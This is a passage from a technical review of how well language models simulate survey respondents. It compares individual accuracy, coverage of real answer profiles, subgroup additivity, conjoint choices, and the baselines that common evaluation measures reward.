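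Park and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than that of Claude Opus 5.5. The same training with only demographics reached 62.2%. One reason for the difference may be that this model had learned how people with various histories answered the same questions that were in the test.

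The SocSci210 experiments support this explanation. On the 170 studies used for training, a fine-tuned model's predictions had a squared correlation of 7.57% with people's deviations. On 40 studies not used for training, its squared correlation was 0.73%, below the 1.77% of GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning. Training on human answers can therefore help a model predict how Anna would answer a question that many other people have answered, but there is little evidence so far that it helps with a new question.

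## Do simulated respondents combine answers as real people do?

A simulation that can't predict Anna's answers could still be useful to a planner if its simulated residents, as a group, hold realistic combinations of views. In September 2026, Kumagae and Kaneko ran the most direct test so far of this profile match. All six language models in their main experiment did worse than a simple program that picks each answer at random, in proportion to the share of real people who gave it, and ignores how a person's answers fit together.

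### The respondent coverage gap

Their measure is the respondent coverage gap mentioned earlier. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take 100 real people who fit a description, such as women in their thirties, and have the model simulate 100 respondents from the same description.
2. For each real person, find the nearest simulated respondent, using the average difference between their answers as the distance.
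3. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, which only the worst-covered 5% of people exceed.
4. Do the same among the real people, using each person's distance from the nearest other real person.
5. Divide the result of step 3 by the result of step 4.

Suppose 95% of the real people have another real person within a distance of 0.20, and 95% have a simulated respondent within 0.25. The gap is then 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. A gap of 1 means the simulated respondents come as close to real people as a second sample of real people would. Using the 95th percentile emphasizes people with unusual views without making the score depend on one very odd respondent.

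Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions each from the American part of the World Values Survey (2,594 people) and the 2024 wave of the ANES (5,453 people). They grouped respondents by combinations of up to eight characteristics, such as age, education and, in the ANES, party. This produced 730 groups from the first survey and 603 from the second. The models answered one question at a time. Each prompt included up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers, so the answers had some chance of being consistent with one another.

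For comparison, they built three statistical generators from the real answers of each group. One draws every answer independently from the group's true shares. Another assumes that the group contains two types of people with different answer shares. The third, a Gaussian copula, also copies how strongly each pair of questions is related. The table gives the average gap over all groups:

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | After correcting shares | ANES | After correcting shares |
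|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 1.150 | 1.370 | 1.232 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.126 | 1.353 | 1.178 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.145 | 1.347 | 1.217 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.137 | 1.332 | 1.194 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.140 | 1.346 | 1.202 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.147 | 1.277 | 1.198 |
| Independent draws | 1.158 | – | 1.250 | – |
| Two types of people | 1.105 | – | 1.143 | – |
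| Copied pairwise relations | 1.041 | – | 1.091 | – |
| Other real people | 1.001 | – | 1.000 | – |

A gap of 1.27 is substantial compared with the result for the independent draws, which score only 1.158 on the World Values Survey even though they contain no link between, say, a person's views on abortion and on religion.

Adding more simulated respondents didn't solve the problem either. In a subset of the World Values Survey groups, using 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real people reduced the gap for independent draws to 1.003, but three language models still had gaps between 1.09 and 1.13.

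### Correcting the answer shares

A language model can get a high score because its respondents combine answers in unrealistic ways or because it gives some answers too often. The uncorrected models had at least the second problem. Their average Jensen-Shannon distance from the true answer shares in the World Values Survey was between 0.31 and 0.45, compared with 0.09 for independent draws. The first half of the paper's title, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, is therefore not true of these models.

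Kumagae and Kaneko therefore changed the simulated answers until the share of each group giving each answer matched the real share. On ordered scales, they moved answers as short a distance as possible. For example, suppose half of the simulated respondents answer 1 and half answer 2, while the real shares are 25% for 1, 25% for 2 and 50% for 3. The correction moves half of the 1s to 2 and all of the original 2s to 3. For options without an order, they changed as few answers as possible.

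This correction helped every model, and all six now did slightly better than independent draws. The size of that improvement over independent draws roughly indicates how much the models had captured about the connections between answers. On the World Values Survey, the corrected models were between 7% and 27% of the way from independent draws to the generator that copies pairwise relations. On the ANES, the range was 11% to 45%. These figures may slightly understate what the models had captured, because the correction treats each question separately and picks at random which respondents to change, so it could break up some combinations that a model had got right.

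The usual measures would not have revealed the remaining problem. After correction, the language models' answer shares were more accurate than any other generator's, including the two with better coverage. The correlation score from *Beyond Marginal Distributions* would not have revealed it either, because shuffling answers within groups leaves the score unchanged. On the World Values Survey, independent draws scored 0.994, and two random halves of the real respondents scored 0.995.

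### Typical profiles and profiles unlike anyone's

Two models can fail to closely match the same number of real people for opposite reasons. One may simulate only typical members of the group, while the other may simulate respondents whose combinations of answers are unlike any real person's.

To distinguish these failures, Kumagae and Kaneko also measured in the opposite direction, from each simulated respondent to the nearest real person. Dividing this distance by the same distance among real people as before gives their off-support ratio. A ratio well above 1 means that some simulated respondents are unusually far from every real person. A ratio below 1, together with a coverage gap above 1, means that simulated respondents cluster near some real people and leave others without a close match.

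Llama 3.3 70B clearly showed crowding on the World Values Survey, with a coverage gap of 1.275 and an off-support ratio of 0.722. Gemma and Gemini Flash-Lite showed the same pattern on both surveys. The other three models had off-support ratios close to 1 on the World Values Survey but between 1.14 and 1.21 on the ANES, so some of their simulated ANES respondents had profiles that hardly resembled any real person's.

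Models whose simulated respondents crowd together can still represent the typical person quite well. When Kumagae and Kaneko replaced the 95th percentile with the median, Gemma's gap on the World Values Survey was 1.144, better than the 1.229 for independent draws. Such a simulation might be good enough for a company that only wants to know how ordinary customers think, but it would not be for anyone looking for people with unusual combinations of views.

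Making the models answer more randomly does little to help them represent the people they miss. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.1 to 1.5 made Qwen's simulated respondents on the World Values Survey less like real ones (the off-support ratio rose from 0.81 to 1.09) and brought them only slightly closer to the people the model had missed (the coverage gap fell from 1.290 to 1.257).

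### How a group label produces a typical member

Suppose a town's residents answer 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and 70% give the more common answer to each. A model told only that someone lives in the town might give the common answer every time. Each answer is the best guess for its question, but only about one resident in 1,250 (0.7²⁰) would give all 20 common answers.

This imaginary typical resident is still fairly close to most real residents. She differs from them on six questions on average, while two residents picked at random differ on an average of 8.4. A hundred copies of her would therefore look realistic if someone checked them one at a time. But about one resident in twenty gives the common answer to ten questions or fewer, and so differs from every copy on at least half of the questionnaire.

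Researchers noticed the lack of variety before anyone measured complete profiles. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, describe an earlier comparison of ChatGPT with the ANES. ChatGPT took on the characteristics of 7,530 respondents from 2016 and 2020 and rated feelings towards groups such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants from 0 to 100. The simulated averages looked realistic, but the answers varied too little.

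The political scientists who ran the study then used regressions to estimate how the ratings depended on characteristics such as age, education and party. In the simulated data, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those for real people, and about a third of the ones that differed had the opposite sign. A researcher could have concluded that a characteristic makes people warmer towards a group when it makes them cooler. The lack of variation also made results look too certain. Based on the simulated data, a survey would need only 33 partisans to detect a rise in hostility between the parties, roughly a tenth of the number implied by the human data.

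Li and colleagues examined how much answers vary within narrow groups. They divided the 2020 ANES respondents into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, and asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models about abortion and unauthorised immigration. In about 30% of the groups, at least 95% of the real people gave the same answer on immigration. Answers from GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models were that uniform in nearly every group. The true gap is probably larger, because the groups averaged only about 16 real people, and a group with one or two members can easily be unanimous by chance.

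However, they read the answers from the models' raw probabilities, which Meister and colleagues had found much less accurate than asking for percentages. Some of the near-unanimity may therefore come from the method. We can't tell from their results how varied GPT-4's answers would have been if it had been asked for percentages.

They propose that the answers lack variety because models learn to maximise the chance of a correct answer, and so give each group's most common answer every time, like the best guesser in the earlier two-group town.

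The results fit this idea. On abortion, GPT-4's answer had a 49% chance of matching that of a random group member, on average, weighting groups by size. This was higher than the 44% it would have scored by perfectly reproducing each group's actual distribution of answers, but lower than the 56% it would have scored by always giving each group's most common answer.

But the explanation remains a hypothesis, and it doesn't follow directly from how models learn to predict text. The usual training loss is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards predicting the true probabilities rather than putting all the probability on the most likely answer. The later training that turns a model into a chatbot seems a more likely cause. Santurkar and colleagues got near-certain answers from a model tuned with human feedback, which is consistent with this.

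The lack of variation also appears outside American politics. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, tested models on unpublished data from a 2010 experiment on buying instant noodles in South Korea, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Some models got close to the average number of packets people would buy. But every model predicted the spread of quantities less accurately than a baseline that ignored the promotion and always used the overall human distribution. Having the models reason before answering made the distributions less accurate.

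Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warned that language models standing in for human participants can "flatten" and "misportray" identity groups. Kumagae and Kaneko connect flattening with crowding, and misportrayal with profiles unlike any real person's, although the earlier paper did not compare complete answer profiles. Flattened respondents might lead a planner to think that all older residents want the same streets, and misportrayed respondents might lead to plans for residents who don't exist.

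### Larger models and richer prompts

Kumagae and Kaneko's main experiment used small or inexpensive models and short prompts, so they also tried several improvements on a smaller set of groups. Some brought the models level with independent draws or slightly ahead, but none matched the generator that copies pairwise relations:

| Change | Model and survey | Gap before | Gap after | Independent draws | Copied pairwise relations |
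|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers in the prompt | Gemma 4 12B, World Values Survey | 1.205 | 1.113 | 1.161 | 1.040 |
| All earlier answers in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B, ANES | 1.274 | 1.156 | 1.266 | 1.086 |
| More reasoning before each answer | GPT-5.4 nano, ANES | 1.390 | 1.253 | 1.266 | 1.086 |
| Larger model | GPT-5.4 nano to GPT-5.4, ANES | 1.390 | 1.262 | 1.266 | 1.086 |
| Larger model | Gemini Flash-Lite to Gemini 3.1 Pro, ANES | 1.356 | 1.250 | 1.266 | 1.086 |

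These are the most favourable cases. Including all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers reduced the gap for every model on both surveys, presumably because the model can then keep later answers consistent with them. But only the two models in the table clearly beat independent draws this way. Larger models and more reasoning moved the simulated respondents towards typical profiles. GPT-5.4's off-support ratio on the ANES was 0.838, compared with 1.189 for the nano version. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a larger coverage gap than Flash-Lite on the World Values Survey.

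The statistical generators had an advantage in the main comparison because they were tested on the same people they had learned from. Kumagae and Kaneko repeated the comparison in larger groups, building the generators from 100 people and testing them on 100 others. On the World Values Survey, the gap rose from 1.047 to 1.088 for the generator that copied pairwise relations and from 1.156 to 1.165 for the one that drew each answer independently. The language models still did worse than all three generators, except that Llama 3.3 70B tied with independent draws on the ANES.

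Even in this fairer comparison, the generators used real answers from the group, which the language models didn't have. Nobody could use such a generator for a group that has never answered the questionnaire. We can therefore use the comparison to judge how realistic the language models' respondents are, but not to choose an alternative for a researcher who has no survey data.

Both surveys covered only US residents, and none of the prompts contained a life story or an interview. Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations predicted individuals much better than simulations based on demographics, so they might also produce more realistic combinations of answers. But as Kumagae and Kaneko point out, Park and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations could predict a person's answers well and still get the relations between attitudes wrong across the sample. A low coverage gap would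 not fully prove that the combinations are realistic either, as the even-and-odd example showed.

### Do the answers of subgroups add up?

In a real survey, the answers of subgroups always average to those of the whole group. A language model responds to each description separately, so its answers for subgroups are not guaranteed to average to its answers for the whole group.

Li and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 about abortion with increasingly detailed descriptions of respondents. When the prompt gave no characteristics, or only sex, race and education, GPT-4's leading answer for the population was that women should always be able to choose an abortion. When the researchers added religion and combined the groups in their real proportions, the leading answer became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest, or when the woman's life is in danger. About 50% of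 the real respondents chose the first answer and 23% the second.

Giving GPT-4 more detail about respondents made its combined answers less accurate. For women, the chance of a match was about 0.5 when GPT-4 knew only the respondent's sex, but about 0.35 when its answers for the most detailed groups were combined. A plausible reason is that mentioning a religion led GPT-4 to give the view most often associated with it, even though many believers disagree.

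The answers on immigration added up much better, but mainly because the larger models gave nearly every group the same answer. If a model predicts that everyone in the town supports car-free streets, its figures for young and old residents will combine perfectly into its figure for the whole town. A simulation can therefore pass an additivity test without representing any disagreement.

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, applied a less demanding test to newer models. They asked the models to rate how harmful various claims could be to particular groups, answering as men, as women and as an average person. If men give a claim 2 out of 6 and women give it 4, the average must lie between 2 and 4, whatever the proportions of men and women.

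The models mostly failed to put the overall average between the averages for men and women. Of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt wording, only 12 did so for at least 80% of the claims, and only two for at least 90%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini did not do markedly better than older models. When Neumann and colleagues also required the same mix of men and women to explain the average for every claim in a topic, 19 of the 96 combinations passed.

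A model can fail this test by a small margin. If its simulated men and women give almost the same rating, its overall average can fall just outside the narrow range between them. On abortion claims, GPT-5-mini's ratings as a man and as a woman differed by only 0.1 points on average. But a real population couldn't produce even a small miss, so an overall average from one prompt and group ratings from others don't describe the same set of people.

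### Choices between combinations

Some surveys ask people to judge combinations directly. In a conjoint experiment, respondents might choose between two hypothetical immigrants who differ in education, occupation and country of origin. Researchers vary these attributes at random to estimate how much each one affects the choice. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, used five models to repeat six published conjoint studies, which included 13 experimental set-ups in total. They gave each simulated respondent the demographics of a real participant and the same options to choose from.

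In all 13 set-ups, every model came close to the human shares for single attributes, such as the percentage of chosen immigrants who had a degree, but this test was easy to pass. Suppose half of the immigrants on offer have a degree, and 60% of the ones people choose do. A simulation that chose at random would get 50%. Hung and colleagues' measures included the Hellinger distance, which is only about 0.07 between these two shares, and anything reliably below 0.3 passed.

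The models did worse on the complete combinations that people chose. In the studies of immigration, climate agreements and housing, every model's choices differed from the human ones by more than chance would explain. In a study of climate migration, none did. In two studies of women in politics, the results depended on the model and its temperature setting. Hung and colleagues caution that where the test found no difference, it may only have lacked the power to detect one, because there were many possible combinations and each was chosen only a few times.

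A model can match how often people choose each attribute but still get the combinations wrong if it misses how people weigh one attribute against another. Suppose people prefer immigrants with degrees, but care much less about degrees when someone is fleeing persecution. A model that always gives a degree the same weight could choose the right percentage of graduates overall but reject too many refugees without degrees.

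The models often got the direction of an attribute's average effect right, but not its size. Their typical error was frequently more than five percentage points, about the size of the median effect in well-known experiments of this kind. They were even less reliable at estimating how effects differed between subgroups, and switching models often changed the estimates by more than sampling error. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer among the strongest. But their accuracy may also have been inflated, because all six studies were already public and their results could have been in the training data.

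## What each measure rewards

A system that knows nothing about individual people can score well on many measures, so we can interpret a score only if we know what a very simple system would score on the same test.

### Four simulations of one town

Suppose the 100 residents of a town answer two questions, one about car-free streets and one about higher parking charges. 55 people say yes to both (YY), 35 say no to both (NN), and 10 want car-free streets without higher parking charges (YN). Support is therefore 65% for the streets and 55% for the charges. Here is how four systems would score, leaving sampling noise aside and using total variation distance:

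| System | Answers correct | Average distance of the answer shares | Distance of the joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws every answer independently from the true shares | 52.5% | 0 | 0.385 |
| Gives everyone the majority answers (YY) | 60% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Hands the real profiles to random residents | 52.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Makes only one kind of error, turning the ten YN residents into YY | 95% | 0.05 | 0.10 |

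The first and third systems score the same on individual accuracy and answer shares. But the first simulates about 19 residents who oppose car-free streets and want higher parking charges, and no real resident holds both views. Both systems also score lower on individual accuracy than the second, which gives all 100 residents the same opinions.

The fourth system is by far the most accurate, and its answer shares are nearly perfect, but it leaves out one type of resident entirely. A planner who used it to find out whether anyone wants car-free streets without higher parking charges would conclude that nobody does, although one resident in ten holds that view. Kumagae and Kaneko's respondent coverage gap would detect the omission because it is based on the worst-covered 5% of people. If only four residents had been YN, it could have missed them too.

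### Measures in common use

Each of the measures that researchers use most has a simple system that does well on it:

| Measure | Simple system that scores well | What the measure can't detect | Baseline to report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence between answer shares | Independent draws from the group's known shares | Answers assigned to the wrong people, or combined unrealistically | An even spread, a second human sample and, for subgroups, the whole population's shares |
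| Exact-match accuracy | The most common answer for everyone | Missing minority answers | The most common answer |
| Mean absolute error | The median answer for everyone | Too little variation between people | The median answer, or the midpoint of the scale if no human answers exist |
| Correlation pooled across questions | The item mean for everyone | Failure to tell people apart, or answers that are all too high or too low | The item means |
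| Log loss, question by question | The group's shares as everyone's probabilities | Unrealistic combinations of answers | The group's shares |

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) reports two useful reference points for distances between answer shares: the distance for an even spread over the options and the distance for a fresh sample of the human respondents. Neither shows whether a model's answers reflect anything specific to a particular group. If 65% of a town and 68% of its older residents support a measure, a system that repeats the town's figure for every group is only 0.03 away from the older residents' shares. Subgroup comparisons therefore also need the whole population's shares as a baseline.

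The same exact-match accuracy can be good or bad depending on the questions. Always giving the most common answer scored 59.3% on Park and colleagues' questions and 46.6% on the Taiwanese study's, so 55% would be poor on the first set and respectable on the second.

Some researchers apply a similar test to groups, checking only whether the model's likeliest answer is also the group's most common one. Suh and colleagues object that this ignores the rest of the distribution. They used OpinionQA to test Modular Pluralism, which combines models trained on different communities' texts. It got the top answer right about 44% of the time, but its average Wasserstein distance from the human distribution was 0.285, much worse than the 0.178 obtained by giving every answer equal probability.

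Mean absolute error rewards answers in the middle, as the earlier rating-scale example showed, but exact-match accuracy can reverse the ranking. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten men of the same age, of whom five answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2. Scored by absolute error, predicting 1 for all ten is 60% accurate, compared with 54% for random draws from the men's true distribution. Scored by exact matches, predicting 1 is 20% accurate, compared with 38% for the random draws.

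The median can never do worse than random draws from the true distribution, because no single prediction has a smaller average absolute error. The midpoint of the scale has no such guarantee, but it needs no data. Kolluri and colleagues found that the midpoint beat random draws from the true answers in 30% of cases across 40 studies.

Researchers also use these measures to choose which version of a model to keep. *Mind the Gaps*, a company's paper about its own simulator, describes selecting versions by exact-match accuracy and absolute error on survey answers, and by how well the model predicts a written account of the person's emotions. The paper warns that a model can do well on absolute error while its answers lose variety, but neither survey measure would penalise that loss.

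Correlations pooled across people and questions also reward typical answers, as noted earlier. If B is the variance of the item means and W is the average variance among people answering the same question, then predicting the item mean for everyone gives a correlation of

√(B / (B + W)).

Predicting each question's average answer for every person can produce a high correlation with individual answers when all questions are pooled. The correlation is 0.77 if the question averages are 20, 50 and 80 and answers to each question have a standard deviation of 20 among people. Correlation also misses constant errors. Raising all of a model's predictions by 15 points would leave it unchanged, even if researchers calculate it separately for each question.

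Log loss applies to systems that give probabilities. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the system gave to the person's actual answer, so lower is better. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means a system gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. But it can make a system with no information about individuals look informed. In the town above, giving everyone a 65% chance of yes on the first question and 55% on the second scores 0.668, compared with 0.693 for giving 50% on both.

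The fourth system from the table has an infinite log loss if it is completely certain of its answers, because it assigns zero probability to the answer that ten people gave. If it puts 99% on each of its answers, its log loss falls to 0.24, far better than the score for predicting the town's shares, but it still predicts the wrong profile for every YN resident. Log loss can therefore give a very good score to a system that almost completely rules out a minority.

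Researchers can also apply log loss to complete profiles. Treating the two answers as independent and using the town's shares for each question gives a loss of 1.34, while giving everyone a 55% chance of YY, 35% of NN and 10% of YN gives a loss of 0.93. Scoring whole profiles therefore rewards knowledge of how answers go together, which scoring one question at a time doesn't. With long questionnaires, this works only for systems that can calculate the probability of a complete set of answers, for example by predicting each answer from the ones before it.

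### What training on answer shares produces

Yao and colleagues developed the training method Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) to address a problem with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way of training chatbots on pairs of responses. DPO raises the probability of the response that people preferred and lowers that of the other. When people disagree, they prefer response A in some pairs and response B in others.

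A short calculation shows why this exaggerates the majority. If a fraction p of the pairs favour A, DPO's loss is smallest when

π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

Here π is the trained model's probability of each response, π₀ is the probability before this training, and β is a setting that controls how far training may move the model. Suppose the model starts out giving the two responses equal probability, 60% of people prefer A, and β is 0.1. The ratio of their probabilities after training is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the trained model gives A roughly 98% of the time.

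GDPO avoids the conflict because, as described earlier, its model picks an opinion before writing a response. One part of the loss fits these picks to the group's shares. The other applies DPO to responses given the chosen opinion, so a response supporting a minority view no longer competes with one supporting the majority view. Yao and colleagues tested this on dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written from GlobalOpinionQA questions. For the larger of their two models, Pythia-2.8B, the average Jensen-Shannon distances from the national shares were:

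| Country | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

These distances are based on the opinions the model picks, which don't always appear in its responses. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of the GDPO model's responses contained the opinion that model had picked, though this was a higher share than for ordinary fine-tuning or DPO. The distribution of views that users read could therefore be further from the national shares than the distribution measured in the table.

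Even a model trained perfectly with GDPO would behave like the first system in the town. The target is a separate set of shares for each question, and every dialogue has a single turn. Nothing in the training connects opinions on one question with opinions on another, and none of the measures compares the output with particular people. GDPO also needs a separate model for each group, and both models in the experiments were small even for 2024.

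Suh and colleagues trained models directly on survey shares. Their dataset, SubPOP, pairs descriptions of subpopulations with those groups' answers to 3,362 questions, giving about 70,000 distributions. The model sees a description such as "lives in the South" and a question. Training then reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model's probabilities fit the group's shares. They used 3,229 questions from Pew for training and tested on other questions, with these average Wasserstein distances for Llama-3-70B:

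| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt without training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Trained on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Fresh human sample | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Prompting closed about 27% of the gap between an even spread of answers and a fresh human sample in both tests. Training closed 57% on OpinionQA and 64% on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. This is good evidence that models can learn something general about how groups answer surveys.

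Suh and colleagues point out that their method needs no individual records. That makes the data easier to collect, but the model can't learn from the data which opinions occur together in one person. Training on individual answers wouldn't necessarily help. If the prompt describes only the group, the average log loss over its members equals the divergence from the group's answer shares plus a constant, so both kinds of training have the same best solution. Individual records help only if the prompt also contains details about the person, such as their other answers.

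Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models on country-level shares in a similar way. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, reran this method on GlobalOpinionQA, keeping the test questions out of training. Compared with a prompt that only named the country, the method reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance for three of four models, most for Mistral-7B (from 0.327 to 0.217). For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance rose from 0.394 to 0.539. Wu and colleagues were promoting a competing method and ran each comparison once, so the poor result may be due more to their rerun than to the method.

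Their own method uses no survey answers for training. It builds demographic groups from public statistics, has a model write several perspectives for each group, and averages the predicted shares. A less realistic mix of people can match the national shares better than a more realistic one. With Phi-3.5, the method's distance from the national shares was 0.275 when it weighted groups by their estimated size and 0.267 when it weighted them equally. The other three models showed the same pattern, though the differences were small. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for larger groups, which helps explain why giving those groups too little weight reduced the overall distance.

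### More realistic spread, less accurate answers

Kolluri and colleagues trained models on individual answers instead, using the 2.9 million responses in SocSci210. They compared two methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to predict the answer each person gave. Their version of DPO contrasts that answer with one from a person with different demographics who saw the same question. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B on 40 studies that were not in the training data, where accuracy is 1 minus the scaled absolute error:

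| System | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o, without training | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| Qwen, before training | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen, DPO | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Resampled human answers | – | 0.125 |

Before training, Qwen was as accurate as GPT-4o but slightly further from the human distributions than an even spread of answers would be. Supervised fine-tuning brought it much closer to those distributions but lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points. Llama-3-8B showed the same trade-off. Its distance from the human distributions fell from 0.219 to 0.153, and its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.1%.

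The lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the models had learned less about individuals. Kolluri and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o scores well partly because its answers cluster near the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.154 for GPT-4o, 0.195 for the fine-tuned Llama and 0.192 for people. Drawing answers at random lowers accuracy even when the probabilities are right, as in the earlier two-group town. Scoring the probabilities with log loss would have separated this effect from any loss of information. Ahn and colleagues separately found that fine-tuning can restore the spread while reducing person match, which suggests that both effects can occur.

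The two goals didn't always conflict. DPO improved both scores over the untrained models, although it improved the distribution score less than supervised fine-tuning did. When the test used new experimental conditions from studies already in the training data, supervised fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 71.0% to 74.2% and cut its distributional distance from 0.219 to 0.077. The model had already learned how people tended to answer those questions, which improves both scores.

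Kolluri and colleagues consider matching the distribution more important for their purpose. Experiments usually compare average answers across treatment groups, and demographics alone can't determine what one person will answer. This is reasonable for screening hypotheses, but it wouldn't justify using the model to speak for a particular participant.

### Why chatbot training helps on some questions and hurts on others

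Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, compared 45 models on 20 datasets covering surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other tasks. Their score builds in a baseline:

S = 100 × [1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)],

where TVD is total variation distance, P the human shares, Q the model's shares and U an even spread. A perfect match scores 100, and an even spread scores 0. (For individual questions, they replace the denominator with its average over the dataset, because it would be zero whenever people split evenly.) The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Much newer models now exist, so these results don't show what is currently possible.

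Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On questions where most people agreed, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people's answers became more divided, and on the most divided questions tuning made the models worse. The correlation between human disagreement and the benefit of tuning was −0.94.

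Their explanation for the harm is that chatbot training concentrates a model's probability on the responses that get high rewards, which is similar to the explanation suggested earlier for GPT-4's near-unanimous answers. A statistical analysis split the average effect into a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute to better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.74 points from less varied answers.

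Another possible reason is that hedging scores well on divided questions. Suppose the average distance between human answers and an even spread is 0.3. Always predicting an even spread then scores 100 on a question where people split 50–50, and −33 where they split 90–10. The best untuned model averaged only 15.9 across the benchmark, so some of these models' advantage on divided questions may come from spreading their answers widely, whatever the question. Hu and colleagues also read untuned models' raw probabilities but asked tuned models for percentages, so training alone may not explain the difference. Reporting the even spread's score separately for divided and undivided questions would show how much hedging contributes.

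The models generally did even worse when asked to simulate a particular group instead of the general population. For the five models in this comparison, scores fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average, and by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they are. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

### Scoring the kinds of match separately

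Researchers who study how people label texts face the same choice between totals and individuals. The people who label the texts, called annotators, may disagree about whether a remark is offensive, for example. A series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements asks teams to predict such disagreements instead of a single correct label. According to *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023), the 2023 competition scored predicted distributions by log loss and single labels by F1, a measure of classification accuracy, and gave priority to the distributions. The organisers' overview, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), left open how useful it is to model individual annotators.

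In the 2025 competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), teams had to predict the distribution of labels for each text in Task A, and the label that a particular annotator gave it in Task B. A team can build a Task A prediction by adding up its Task B predictions, but not the reverse. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict individual annotators' labels, then added these up to get competitive distributions. Task B also has simple baselines. If an annotator calls nearly every text offensive, always predicting "offensive" for that person will be accurate without any understanding of the texts.

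Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, went further and scored distributions, relationships between variables, and individuals separately. They used a survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 South Koreans judged the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. Each person's discernment is their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones. Choi and colleagues gave the simulation methods at most 74 people's answers and tested them on the other 1,392 people:

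| Method | Relationships (higher is better) | Distance between distributions | Correlation across people | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Prompt with five people's answers, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Prompt with five people's answers, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
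| Fine-tuned to write its answers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned with an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The first column measures how well each method reproduces the links between discernment and twelve characteristics, such as age and trust in intuition. If x stands for the twelve real correlations and y for the simulated ones, the score is

ρ_c = 2 Cov(x, y) / [Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²].

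Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure falls if the simulated links are consistently too strong or too weak. The second column gives the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated distributions of discernment. This is a stricter test than comparing answer shares claim by claim, because a person's discernment depends on all 36 answers. Shuffling each claim's answers among people would leave the shares unchanged but usually make their discernment scores too similar.

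A single score would have hidden large differences between the methods. Giving the model five people's answers and all the claims at once produced the second-best distribution but the worst relationships. Asking about one claim at a time without examples did well on relationships and individuals but produced a much less accurate distribution. On the measures of individual accuracy, the method with the highest correlation had a slightly larger average error than the two prompts that asked about one claim at a time. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that gives everyone the same typical discernment score, so it is unclear how hard an error of 0.58 is to achieve.

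Fine-tuning with a classifier scored best on three of the four measures, but only its lead on matching the distribution clearly exceeded the uncertainty from sampling respondents. Its correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in people's discernment. Choi and colleagues used one survey, one small model for fine-tuning and one selection of 74 people, so the ranking could change in another setting.

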